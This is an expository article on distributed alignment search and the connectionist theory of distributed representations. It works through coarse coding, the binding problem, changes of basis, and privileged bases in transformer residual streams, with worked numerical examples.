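# Distributed alignment search and the connectionist view of distributed representations

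## Units, patterns and the question of what carries a concept

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing whether an artificial neural network carries out a particular human-readable algorithm, and for locating the algorithm's intermediate quantities, called high-level variables, inside the network. An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple numerical elements joined by adjustable connections. Training sets the connections, and nobody specifies what each element is for. DAS builds on the older idea that a network may represent a concept by a pattern across many elements, none of which stands for the concept alone. If that idea is right, an explanation that gives each element a meaning can describe every element accurately and still miss what the network computes.

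The idea took its best-known form in the work of the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) research group, whose models are also called "connectionist". Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, date the project to December 1981, when they and Geoffrey Hinton decided to write a book on network models. A discussion group began meeting at the University of California, San Diego, in January 1982. The book appeared in 1986 in two volumes, one on foundations and one on psychological and biological models. The sixteen people named on the title page include Francis Crick, Terrence Sejnowski, Jeffrey Elman and Paul Smolensky. The group opposed the view that the mind works like a digital computer, applying explicit rules to discrete symbols. According to Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, that view had largely shaped cognitive psychology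 from the late 1950s through the 1970s.

Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman developed DAS at Stanford University. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), they objected that earlier methods of this type, including their own, relied on the assumption that each variable of an algorithm would occupy its own separate set of neurons. They called this assumption localist, saw no reason to make it in advance, and credited the PDP volumes with the insight that one neuron can play several conceptual roles.

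### Units, layers and weights

A unit, or neuron, is one element of a network, and its activation is a single number. Units usually come in layers. Input units take their values from outside, output units give the network's answer, and hidden units connect only to other units. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. In the common case the activation of unit *i* is

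a_i = F(Σ_j w_ij a_j),

where a_j is the activation of a unit that feeds into it, w_ij is the weight of the connection from *j* to *i*, and F is a fixed function, often one that flattens out at high and low values.

An activation vector lists the activations of all the units at one place in the network for one input, so a layer of 1,000 units gives a vector of 1,000 numbers. The vector changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Rogers and McClelland describe the usual geometric interpretation, in which each unit is one dimension of a space, an activation vector is a point in that space, and similar patterns of activity are points close together.

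### Local and distributed representation

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart define the two schemes in *Distributed Representations*, the third chapter of the 1986 work. In a local representation, one unit stands for one entity. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Both conditions are required, so ten units that all stand only for "dog" are duplicates of a single local unit and do not form a distributed representation.

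Hinton and colleagues expected a network to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with each concept's pattern distributed within a module rather than across the whole network. They described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Finding that one region of a brain or network specialises in faces is therefore consistent with their view. They also saw distributed patterns as one way to implement symbolic schemes in a parallel network, not as an alternative to them, though the symbolic description might then capture only the coarse features of the underlying machinery. This position is compatible with DAS, which looks for an algorithm's variables inside a distributed network, but it also gives a reason to expect that the algorithm will sometimes match the network only approximately.

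The volumes are less settled than their definitions suggest on whether individual units have meaning. The second chapter describes the units of a distributed representation as standing for small, feature-like entities. The opening chapter, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton's *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, allows that units may have no particular meaning as individuals. The difference matters greatly to anyone who wants to explain a network one unit at a time, because a list of the features that units stand for would be true, if incomplete, on the first view, but there would be nothing to list if units had no individual meaning.

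### Knowledge in weights, concepts in activity

Readers of the PDP volumes often conflate two claims that Rogers and McClelland list as separate tenets. The first, about memory, is that what a network has learned is stored in its connection weights, with each weight typically contributing to many memories. The second, about processing, is that a concept, while it is active, is a pattern of activity over many units.

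A model from the opening chapter shows that a network can keep its knowledge in weights without representing concepts as distributed patterns. McClelland and colleagues describe a small memory for the members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Every man has a unit of his own, with excitatory connections to units for his name, age, occupation and so on. Switching on the name "Lance" activates Lance's unit, which in turn activates the units for his properties. The network contains no stored copy of Lance's record, only connection strengths that re-create the record on demand. Yet the scheme has one unit per man, which makes it local. (The border is not perfectly sharp. Hinton and colleagues concede that activating a local unit can also set off a broad pattern elsewhere, and that the main difference is whether some single unit serves as a "handle" for the concept.)

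The same chapter's pattern associator has both properties. Four units encode the sight of an object and four encode its smell, with sixteen weights between them. The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and the sight of a steak is (−1, +1, −1, +1). To store one association, the modeller sets each weight to a quarter of the product of the two activations it connects. To store both, the modeller adds the two sets of weights. The second smell unit should be −1 for the rose and +1 for the steak, and its four incoming weights are −0.5, +0.5, 0 and 0. The rose then gives (−0.5)(+1) + (0.5)(−1) = −1, and the steak gives (−0.5)(−1) + (0.5)(+1) = +1. The same sixteen weights store both associations, and both objects are patterns over the same units. The summed weights reproduce both smells exactly because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated.

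DAS bears directly on the claim about activity, not the claim about weights. It replaces parts of a trained network's activation vectors, without changing the weights, and measures the effect on the output. A good result is evidence that part of the activity carries a variable during processing. It does not show which weights hold the knowledge for computing that variable, or whether those weights also serve other purposes.

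### Basis, rotation and subspace

To look for concepts in patterns, one needs a way to describe an activation vector other than unit by unit. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a hand-built network that has two hidden units and decides whether two statements, *p* and *q*, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the hidden activations are

h₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

h₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

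where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°. Neither unit stands for *p* or for *q*: each one changes when either statement changes.

A basis is the set of axes in which one describes a vector. The standard basis has one axis per unit, so the numbers h₁ and h₂ are the description in the standard basis. A rotation is a change to new axes by an orthogonal matrix, which keeps all lengths and angles as they were. Turning the description back through 20° gives two new coordinates:

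y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

| Input (*p*, *q*) | Standard basis (h₁, h₂) | Rotated basis (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) |

The new coordinates are *p* and *q*. Nothing in the network has changed, and the vector for (1, 1) has length 1.41 in both coordinate systems.

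In the standard basis, the direction that carries *p* is (0.94, 0.34). All multiples of that direction form a line through the origin. This line is a subspace, which is the set of vectors spanned by one or more directions. In a layer of 1,000 units, a variable might need a subspace of many dimensions. The axis of a single unit is also a subspace, so a search over subspaces can include single units as well as possibilities that a unit-by-unit search leaves out.

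Noah Goodman, a DAS author, and James McClelland, a PDP founder, have since used this approach together. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks on counting tasks and concluded that they could interpret the activity as simple symbolic algorithms if they looked at subspaces rather than individual neurons. The algorithms matched the activity very closely in some networks and approximately in others, and in some cases the match failed altogether.

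### Explaining a network one unit at a time

A single-unit explanation assigns a meaning or role to an individual unit, as in "this neuron detects pets". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the goal of most such explanations as a human-readable approximation of the function from an input to the unit's activation. A good explanation identifies both the inputs that activate the unit strongly and those that do not. The framework applies to any function that maps an input to a single number, so it covers directions in activation space as well as neurons.

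Having one unit stand for one thing is attractive because, as Hinton and colleagues observe, the structure of the hardware then mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it. An engineer could inspect such a network part by part, and perhaps find and remove a part with an unwanted function. Oikarinen and colleagues list model safety and reliability among their reasons for wanting neuron explanations. But Hinton and colleagues also warned in their 1986 chapter that someone who has wired up a local network by hand may feel that they understand it, and that this feeling can be an illusion if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

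Judging an explanation of even one neuron takes care. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active for pictures of two dogs and a cat but inactive for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An evaluator who looks only at the pictures that activate the neuron will give "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. Only the other three pictures reveal that "animal" is too broad, because they show animals too. Of the 18 scoring measures they tested, five passed two basic checks for explanations that are too broad or too narrow.

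In 2023 Bills and colleagues proposed an automated method for explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) treats this work as seminal. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the explanations had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real activations of more than 1,000 neurons, but failed for the vast majority. One obstacle is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from a small model in Google's Gemma 3 family, where one neuron responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages and another to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

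Such neurons fit the half of the 1986 definition that says each unit takes part in representing many concepts, but they do not establish the other half, that each concept is represented by a pattern over many units. For example, a neuron that responds to both chemistry and software does not show that chemistry is represented by a pattern over many neurons, or that the network uses such a pattern.

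### Information present and information used

Most evidence about what units respond to is correlational. Researchers record activations and note which inputs go with them. Probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from the activations, extend this approach to whole activation vectors. High accuracy means the activations contain the information. But, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the information may be left over from earlier processing, and later computation may never use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it.

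To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change its activations and observe the output. The standard method is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Researchers run the network on one input, called the base, replace part of its internal state with the value that part takes on another input, called the source, and let the computation continue. If the output moves towards the output for the source, the replaced part influences the output.

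Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested one network with both probes and interventions and got different answers. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps an activation vector for each, to count black shapes until it made no errors. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contained shapes, but replacing the vectors of those patches no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying the vector of one shape from a two-shape image into the run on a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that shape was present in both images. The study used a single trained network and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that the two tests can disagree but not how often they do.

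Interventions can also show that part of a network affects the output without showing what that part represents. When Huang and Chang copied the vector of one shape from a four-shape image into the run on a one-shape image, the answer rose to 2 at some layers and never to 4. The vector affected the answer but did not behave like a stored total. To show that a part carries a particular variable, a researcher also needs a prediction of the output for each replacement. In DAS, the proposed algorithm provides these predictions.

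## Why spreading a concept over many units can be efficient

There is little point in testing patterns of activity unless networks have some reason to use them. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues gave several reasons. Most concern how many units a network needs to distinguish a given number of things or link them to one another. The calculations are about idealized, hand-designed codes, so they establish what a distributed code can do but not whether a trained network will adopt one.

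### The binding problem

Suppose a network has to represent the position of a dot on a plane using units that are either on or off. One way to do this with few units is to divide them into an X group and a Y group and give each unit an interval of one coordinate. A dot turns on one unit in each group, and precision grows in proportion to the number of units.

The scheme fails when there are two dots because of the binding problem. Two units are then on in each group, and nothing indicates which x goes with which y. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) produce exactly the same activity as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁).

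Conjunctive coding solves this problem with units that respond to combinations of values. In the simplest version, the designer divides the plane into small squares and gives each square its own unit. This local code needs many units, because if features vary along *k* dimensions, *n* units can distinguish only about n^(1/k) values on each dimension. A million units can distinguish 1,000 values per dimension on a plane but only 10 in a six-dimensional space, and Hinton and colleagues count six dimensions for a short edge in three-dimensional space. Each unit is also off nearly all the time, whereas an on/off unit conveys the most information when it is on half the time.

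### Coarse coding

Coarse coding replaces the small squares with large, overlapping zones. A unit is on whenever the dot is in its zone, so one dot turns on many units and each unit is on for many positions. Hinton and colleagues assume round zones of equal radius *r* with randomly scattered centres. They measure accuracy by moving the dot along a straight line and counting how often the set of active units changes.

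The set changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone, so every zone on the line's path contributes two changes. The line passes through a zone if the zone's centre lies within a distance *r* of the line. On a plane those centres fill a strip whose area is proportional to *r*. In *k* dimensions they fill a cylinder whose cross-section is proportional to r^(k−1). With *n* zones, the accuracy *a* is therefore

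a ∝ n r^(k−1).

At *k* = 6, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. Accuracy also grows in proportion to *n*, rather than to its *k*th root.

Suppose a network uses 10,000 units to represent the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. If each unit covers its own small square, the network can distinguish 100 positions along a line from side to side. If each unit instead responds to dots within a circular zone of radius 0.1, the line passes through about 2,000 zones, and the set of active units changes about 4,000 times along it, ignoring edge effects. A single dot turns on roughly 300 units. Someone who examined these units one at a time could describe each one correctly and still wrongly conclude that the network locates dots only to within a fifth of the square's width.

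The gain depends on two conditions. Features must be sparse, because if several dots fall in the same zones, the active units no longer determine where each dot is. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest zones about as wide as the usual distance between dots that are present together. The task must also require neighbouring features to have similar effects, because nearby dots turn on nearly the same units and, if later units just add up their inputs, will have nearly the same effects. Hinton and colleagues expect this similarity to suit spatial tasks at a fine enough scale.

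The derivation also assumes units without noise. Eurich and Schwegler, in *Coarse coding*, likewise calculated that particularly large receptive fields (the zones to which neurons respond) give high resolution. Other analyses of biological neurons are less favourable to wide zones. Zhang and Sejnowski, in *Neuronal Tuning*, used Fisher information, which measures how precisely noisy responses determine a value, and found that the effect of widening the zones depends crucially on the number of dimensions. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, extended that work to features with a limited range. They found that narrow zones were more accurate in one or two dimensions, and that there was a best width from three dimensions upwards. Their two-dimensional result is the opposite of the 1986 formula's. Pouget and colleagues (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning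 Curves*, concluded that neither width is better in general, because the answer depends on how the noise in different neurons is correlated.

The on/off assumption matters more for artificial networks. Hinton and colleagues made it deliberately, because a single unit with unlimited precision could carry unlimited information. Today's artificial units have graded activations, and two of them could hold the coordinates of a dot to many decimal places. The factor of 32 is correct for on/off codes but is weak evidence about how a modern language model stores information.

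### Conjunctions without a unit for each item

Spelling doesn't meet the condition that neighbours need similar effects, because changing one letter can turn a word into a non-word. Hinton and colleagues consider the eight strings made of *w* or *l*, then *i* or *e*, then *g* or *r*, of which only *wig* and *leg* count as words. A decision unit has to switch on for those two and stay off for the other six.

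Suppose each letter has its own unit, and the decision unit switches on when its total input exceeds a threshold θ. Write W for the weight from the *w* unit, and so on. The two words require

W + I + G > θ and L + E + G > θ,

while the non-words *weg* and *lig* require

W + E + G ≤ θ and L + I + G ≤ θ.

Adding the first pair gives W + I + L + E + 2G > 2θ. Adding the second pair gives the same sum, which must now be at most 2θ. No choice of weights can satisfy both. Every string has its own pattern over the letter units, so the information is all present, but the decision unit cannot use it in that form.

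One unit per word would solve the problem, but so would units for the letter pairs *wi* and *le*. If the *wi*, *le* and *g* units each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, *wig* and *leg* each produce an input of 2, and no other string produces more than 1. The code is conjunctive, but it is also distributed, because the *wi* and *g* units together represent *wig*, the *g* unit takes part in both words, and the *wi* unit is also on for the non-word *wir*. Hinton and colleagues add that it is hard to know in advance how many items a conjunction must combine, and they leave the choice to learning procedures.

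A similar proposal for representing sentences is that a network would first combine each participant with its role, so that "chimpanzee as the one who likes" gets its own pattern, and then add the combined patterns. The pattern for "chimpanzee" alone need not appear in the sum. An investigator who knows the pattern for a concept in isolation could therefore fail to find it when the concept is part of a sentence.

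*Relational Composition* (2024) discusses binding mechanisms that use "ID" vectors, which encode information by reference rather than by value. Such a vector may have no interpretation in terms of the network's inputs, processing or outputs, so a search for vectors with recognisable meanings could miss it.

### Linking words to unrelated meanings

Hinton and colleagues calculated how well a distributed code could map the spellings of simple words to their meanings, a task for which one unit per word seems the natural solution. A simple word's spelling gives almost no clue to its meaning. Arbitrary mappings like this, in which similar inputs need unrelated outputs, should be the hardest case for a distributed code.

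Their network has three layers. Units for letters in particular positions feed an intermediate layer, which feeds units for elementary features of meaning. Each intermediate unit responds to a set of words, such as all four-letter words beginning with HE, and sends input to the unit for every feature in the meaning of any word in that set. A feature unit switches on only if it receives input from all the active intermediate units. The correct features always meet this condition, so the only possible errors are false features that meet it by chance.

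The chance of such an error depends on three quantities:

- *u* is the number of intermediate units that each word activates.
- *w* is the number of words in each unit's set.
- *p* is the proportion of all words whose meaning includes the feature in question.

Consider a feature that does not belong to the word being read. One active unit's set contains *w* − 1 other words. The probability that none of them has the feature is (1 − p)^(w−1), so the probability that at least one does, and that the unit therefore sends input to the feature, is 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1). The false feature switches on only if this happens for all *u* active units, which has probability

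f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

With *u* = 5, *w* = 5 and *p* = 0.1, this is (1 − 0.9⁴)⁵ = 0.344⁵, or about 0.005. With *p* = 0.01 it is about 1 in 10 million.

These settings save no units, however. If every word activates *u* units and every unit covers *w* words, the network needs *u*/*w* units per word, which is one each when *u* = *w*. The savings come from larger sets:

| *u* | *w* | Intermediate units for 1,000 words | *f* at *p* = 0.1 | *f* at *p* = 0.01 |
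|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.0048 | 0.000000095 |
| 5 | 10 | 500 | 0.086 | 0.0000048 |
| 10 | 40 | 250 | 0.85 | 0.000013 |
| 5 | 40 | 125 | 0.92 | 0.0036 |

The large sets work well when a feature belongs to one word in a hundred, but they are useless when it belongs to one word in ten. Even in the first case, an error rate that looks negligible for one feature can add up across many features. With 1,000 features and 10 per word, the bottom row gives an average of 3.5 false features per word, while the row above it, with twice as many units, gives about one for every 80 words.

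The formula is derived from assumptions, including that the other words in a set are a random sample with respect to meaning. Hinton and colleagues point out that it does not account for improvements from learning, which could adjust individual weights, or from connections among the feature units, which could suppress implausible combinations. It also doesn't show whether a network would learn such a code, since the designer chooses the sets and the connections. The chapter's trained simulation is evidence that a network can learn a shared code for an arbitrary mapping, but not that the code saves units, because it used 20 intermediate units for 20 words.

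### Automatic generalization

Hinton and colleagues also argued that distributed codes generalize without a separate mechanism for doing so. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a distributed code, the network stores the new fact by changing the weights that lead out of the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the change also affects what the network infers about gorillas.

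Suppose, for example, that each ape's pattern has two halves, one shared by all apes and one specific to the species, and that learning splits every correction equally between them. The output is 1 for "likes onions" and 0 for "does not", and all weights start at zero. Learning that chimpanzees like onions puts 0.5 on the shared half and 0.5 on the chimpanzee half, so the output for gorillas rises from 0 to 0.5. If the network then learns that gibbons do not like onions, the shared half falls to 0.25, and after the same lesson about orangutans it falls to 0.125. The output for gorillas also falls to 0.125, while the chimpanzee half stays at 0.5. This matches what Hinton and colleagues expected, since the later facts suggest that liking onions is peculiar to chimpanzees.

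A local code with separate chimpanzee and gorilla units would need an extra process, such as activation spreading between units for similar concepts, to transfer what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas. In a distributed code, this transfer helps only when similar patterns represent things that behave alike, and otherwise it causes interference. Hinton and colleagues listed choosing a suitable pattern for each item among the difficult problems still to solve.

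Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, thought that the generalization came mostly from this choice of patterns. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), he complained that modellers picked the properties a particular generalization required, built their patterns from those properties, and then found that the network generalized appropriately. A different generalization over the same words required a separate experiment with a different set of patterns. This objection is fair to raise against models with hand-chosen patterns, but it has less force against networks that learn their own hidden patterns, which is one reason evidence from trained networks matters.

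Saving units can also conflict with generalization. *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (Olah, 2023) separates two ideas that are often both called "distributed". In composition, a network represents a green square by combining a feature for green with a feature for square, and what it learns about green things carries over to new shapes. In superposition, a network represents more features in a layer than there are units. Four on/off units can give each of 16 coloured shapes its own pattern, but then there may be no consistent pattern for green.

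A single code cannot fully provide both a large number of distinct items and the freedom to combine them. Since *m* on/off units have 2^m possible states, they can store 2^m items if only one item occurs at a time, but only *m* features if every combination of features must be possible. A code can provide some of both when few features are active together, which is again the sparsity condition.

### Feldman's case for compact codes

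Feldman argued for compact codes, which represent each concept with overlapping activity in between 3 and 100 units. He rejected both one unit per concept and "holographic" codes, in which every concept is a pattern over all the units in a system.

Feldman argued against single units partly because they would require too many neurons. Six visual properties with 10 distinguishable values each have a million combinations, so covering them all would require a million units at each point of the visual field. With about a million points, that makes 10¹² units, more than the roughly 10¹¹ neurons in a brain. Feldman's solution resembles coarse coding. Each unit is finely tuned to one property and coarsely tuned to the others, and the overlap between active units identifies the combination. He calculated that 1,920 units per point are enough if the coarse tuning spans five values. He was less worried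 about neurons dying, since three to five copies of each unit would protect against that.

Feldman objected that holographic codes are prone to cross-talk. If the patterns for two concepts each cover most of a system, presenting both at once produces a garbled mixture. Drawing on an analysis by David Willshaw, he noted that a memory of this type is reliable only if the number of active units per concept grows with the logarithm of the total number of units, which suggests about 20 active units in a network of a million. *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks* (Rolls and Treves, 1990) offers some support with formal models in which sparse coding can increase the storage capacity of some associative memories.

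Spreading a concept over many units can also require more wiring. Linking a concept's *N* units directly to *M* other concepts takes N × M connections, but routing the links through one intermediate unit takes N + M. For a 1,000-unit pattern linked to 50 concepts, that is 50,000 connections against 1,050. Feldman concluded that a concept needs a compact "handle" if it has internal structure, enters into relations or has to pass between subsystems. He was also not persuaded by the reply, developed by Paul Smolensky in the PDP volumes, that a change of axes turns one kind of code into the other.

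The two sides disagreed less than Feldman's rhetoric suggests. Hinton and colleagues did not propose spreading concepts over a whole brain, and their table of error rates uses between 5 and 100 units per word, almost exactly Feldman's range. Both sides doubted that a network could easily find one spare unit for a new concept. Hinton and colleagues calculated that among a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one is connected to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. Feldman put the chance of finding a single suitable unit at essentially zero, but thought that a suitable cluster of about 20 units was quite likely to exist.

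They disagreed mainly about how far the units should form explicit hierarchies, with identifiable places for a horse's head or leg. A compact code whose units overlap is still distributed in the 1986 sense, and a single unit is still ambiguous. But the relevant group of units might be small enough for someone trying to explain the network to find without considering the whole layer.

### What small trained networks learn

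None of these arguments shows that training produces overlapping codes. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) examined whether it does, using networks small enough to understand by reading their weights. One network had 16 on/off inputs, 16 hidden units and one output. Its task was to detect whether both inputs in any of eight designated pairs were on.

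Training produced overlapping conjunctive codes, even though the network had enough hidden units to give each pair its own and leave eight unused. Inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, both had positive weights to the same six hidden units, one of which also served three other pairs. Each of the six had a negative bias, so its signal was strong only when both inputs were on. Inputs 3 and 4 are not a pair, and their codes shared only two units. Turning both on produced a weaker false signal, which was cancelled by another hidden unit with a negative connection to the output.

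This held for more than one network. Adler and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on ten random sets of pairs each and tried to recover the pairs from the first layer's weights alone. When the network had enough training data to learn the task well, they almost always recovered the complete set.

Efficiency cannot explain this result, because the network had room for a local code. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent is more likely to settle on an overlapping solution because there are many more overlapping solutions than local ones. If they are right, spare capacity does not guarantee that individual units will have separate meanings.

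Adler and colleagues tested the capacity of such codes on a harder task. Networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units had to detect whether all four inputs in any designated group were on. As the number of groups increased from 2 to 64, training errors began to build up when it reached about the number of hidden units. Theoretical constructions, including one by the same researchers, can compute more conjunctions than they have units. Gradient descent did not find a comparably efficient solution in this experiment, even though the trained networks used overlapping codes.

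## Why the choice of coordinates matters

The networks that Adler and colleagues trained had spare units but still spread each pair of inputs over several of them. We can list such a network's activations exactly, unit by unit, but this may be an awkward way to describe what the network represents. Paul Smolensky proposed an alternative in *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models* (1986), chapter 22 of the PDP volumes. DAS takes from this chapter its central idea that the axes along which concepts appear need not be the axes of the units.

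### Two descriptions of the same state

One way to describe a network's state is to list the activation of every unit. Another is to choose a set of activity patterns and list how strongly each is present. If a concept corresponds to one of these patterns, it appears as a single number only in the second list.

Moving between the two lists is a change of basis, which Michael Jordan explains in his chapter on linear algebra in Rumelhart and McClelland's first volume. Write the chosen patterns as the columns of a matrix Y. If *v* lists the unit activations and *v\** lists the pattern strengths, then

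v = Y v\* and v\* = Y⁻¹ v,

where Y⁻¹ is the inverse of Y, the matrix that undoes it. The inverse exists only if there are as many patterns as units and no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. In Jordan's example, two units have activations (2, 1) and the patterns are (1, −1) and (½, 1). The pattern strengths are 1 and 2, because 1 × (1, −1) + 2 × (½, 1) = (2, 1).

When patterns are not at right angles, as here, the strength of each one depends on which others are on the list. If we keep (1, −1) but replace the other pattern with (1, 1), the strengths become 0.5 and 1.5. The strength of (1, −1) has halved, although neither the state nor that pattern has changed. If the patterns are all at right angles to one another, the state's projection onto a pattern determines that pattern's strength, whatever the others are.

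DAS uses only orthogonal matrices, so its axes are always at right angles. Researchers can therefore change the content of one subspace without changing the content of any direction at right angles to it. But if a network's concepts lie along directions that are not at right angles to each other, no rotation can give each concept its own axis.

### Linear networks

Suppose a network of two units updates its state by multiplying it by a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2):

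new a₁ = 2a₁ + a₂

new a₂ = a₁ + 2a₂

Now describe the same network by two patterns, A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1). The strength of A is s = (a₁ + a₂)/2, and the strength of B is d = (a₁ − a₂)/2. Adding and subtracting the two update rules gives

new s = 3s

new d = d.

For example, the state (3, 1) has strengths 2 and 1. The rule for units turns it into (7, 5), which has strengths 6 and 1, as the rule for patterns predicts.

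Jordan derives the general formula by taking a detour: convert the pattern strengths into activations, apply W, and convert the result back. The matrix for patterns is therefore

W\* = Y⁻¹ W Y.

In this example W\* has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The zeros mean that neither pattern affects the other. They appear because A and B are eigenvectors of W, vectors that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Most other pairs of patterns would influence each other, but a matrix would still give an exact rule for their strengths.

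One person could describe this network as two interacting units and another as two patterns that don't interact, and both would predict every future state correctly. As Jordan explains, the behavior of a linear model depends only on which input vectors are combinations of which others, and a change of basis preserves those relations. Smolensky called this an isomorphism of levels, meaning that the laws for patterns have the same form as the laws for units. A linear network with distributed concepts therefore behaves exactly like some other linear network with one unit per concept.

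This weakens single-unit explanations of linear networks. Nothing in an undamaged network's operation makes the unit axes a better guide to its computation than any other axes. The unit axes do matter if something damages a unit. For instance, setting the first unit to zero in the state (1, 1) halves A and introduces some of B.

### A nonlinearity applied unit by unit

Purely linear networks are too weak to be of much use. Jordan points out that if one layer multiplies its input by N and the next multiplies the result by M, a single layer with the matrix MN does the same job. So adding linear layers doesn't let a network compute anything new, and a threshold unit on top of them still could not pick out *wig* and *leg* from letter units. Useful networks therefore pass each weighted sum through a nonlinear function.

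A common choice today is rectification, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With rectification the two-unit network becomes

new a₁ = max(0, 2a₁ + a₂)

new a₂ = max(0, a₁ + 2a₂).

When the network starts with pattern B alone, its state is (1, −1). The weighted sums are 1 and −1, and rectification turns them into 1 and 0. The new state (1, 0) contains A and B at strength 0.5 each, so the network has turned half of B into A.

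With rectification, the two descriptions no longer define equivalent networks. In a network with one unit for A and one for B, using W\*, the sums would be 0 for A and 1 for B. Neither is negative, so the same rectification would leave B at strength 1.

It is still possible to write an exact rule for the patterns:

new s = ½[max(0, 3s + d) + max(0, 3s − d)]

new d = ½[max(0, 3s + d) − max(0, 3s − d)]

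The rule is now more complicated for patterns than for units, because what happens to B depends on how much of A is present. If A and B both start at strength 1, B stays at 1. If A starts at 0 instead, B falls to 0.5. The nonlinearity gives the unit axes special standing in that only the units still follow the simple rule of a weighted sum and a cut-off.

This special standing has limits. When *s* is positive and *d* lies between −3*s* and 3*s*, neither weighted sum is negative, so rectification changes nothing and the patterns again follow the simple rules 3*s* and *d*. Jordan points out that many nonlinear systems behave linearly over some range. How well a description in terms of patterns works can therefore depend on which states a network's inputs actually produce, which algebra alone cannot determine. A simple rule for a unit's activation also does not imply that the unit represents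 a concept. Feldman was right that a change of axes cannot always turn one code into another without drawbacks, but that alone is not a reason to expect units to be meaningful.

DAS does not need the equivalence to hold either. It rotates an activation vector, replaces part of it, and rotates the result back before the network continues, so the next nonlinearity still acts on the original units. Without a replacement, the two rotations would cancel and leave the network's output unchanged.

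### Privileged bases in transformers

Modern language models use a type of network called a transformer, and whether the unit axes have special standing depends on the part of the network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021) call a basis privileged if something about the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes.

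For each position in a text, a transformer keeps an activation vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by adding its own output. Suppose we rotate the whole stream with a matrix R, then multiply every matrix that reads from it by R⁻¹ and every matrix that writes to it by R. The rotations cancel, so the network computes the same outputs as before, although normalization steps need a small extra adjustment. By this argument, the architecture gives the individual dimensions of the residual stream no special role.

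The argument does not apply to the hidden units inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks. These blocks apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately, so changing the surrounding weights cannot compensate for a rotation of the hidden layer. Searching for meaningful single units is therefore better motivated there than in the residual stream.

Trained transformers do not follow the theory exactly. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers and colleagues (2022) found that extremely large activations in big language models were concentrated in a handful of the residual stream's thousands of dimensions, which should not happen if no axis is special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause. They measured the kurtosis of the activations, a statistic that is large when a few values are far bigger than the rest. It should be about 3 without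 preferred axes, but it was far higher in trained models.

The researchers ruled out layer normalization and limited numerical precision as causes of the alignment with the axes, and provisionally attributed it to Adam, a common training algorithm. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its behavior depends on the axes in which the weights are written. When the researchers placed fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the weights that Adam adjusts, the alignment disappeared and the models performed about as well. Units in the residual stream can therefore become unusual as a side effect of training, even when the computation doesn't require it. Finding such a unit gives a researcher some reason to investigate it, but much less reason to assume that it represents something.

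### More features than dimensions

A rotation can separate concepts that lie along different directions only if the layer has enough dimensions for all of them. In superposition, a network represents more features than the layer has units, so a rotation cannot separate them all.

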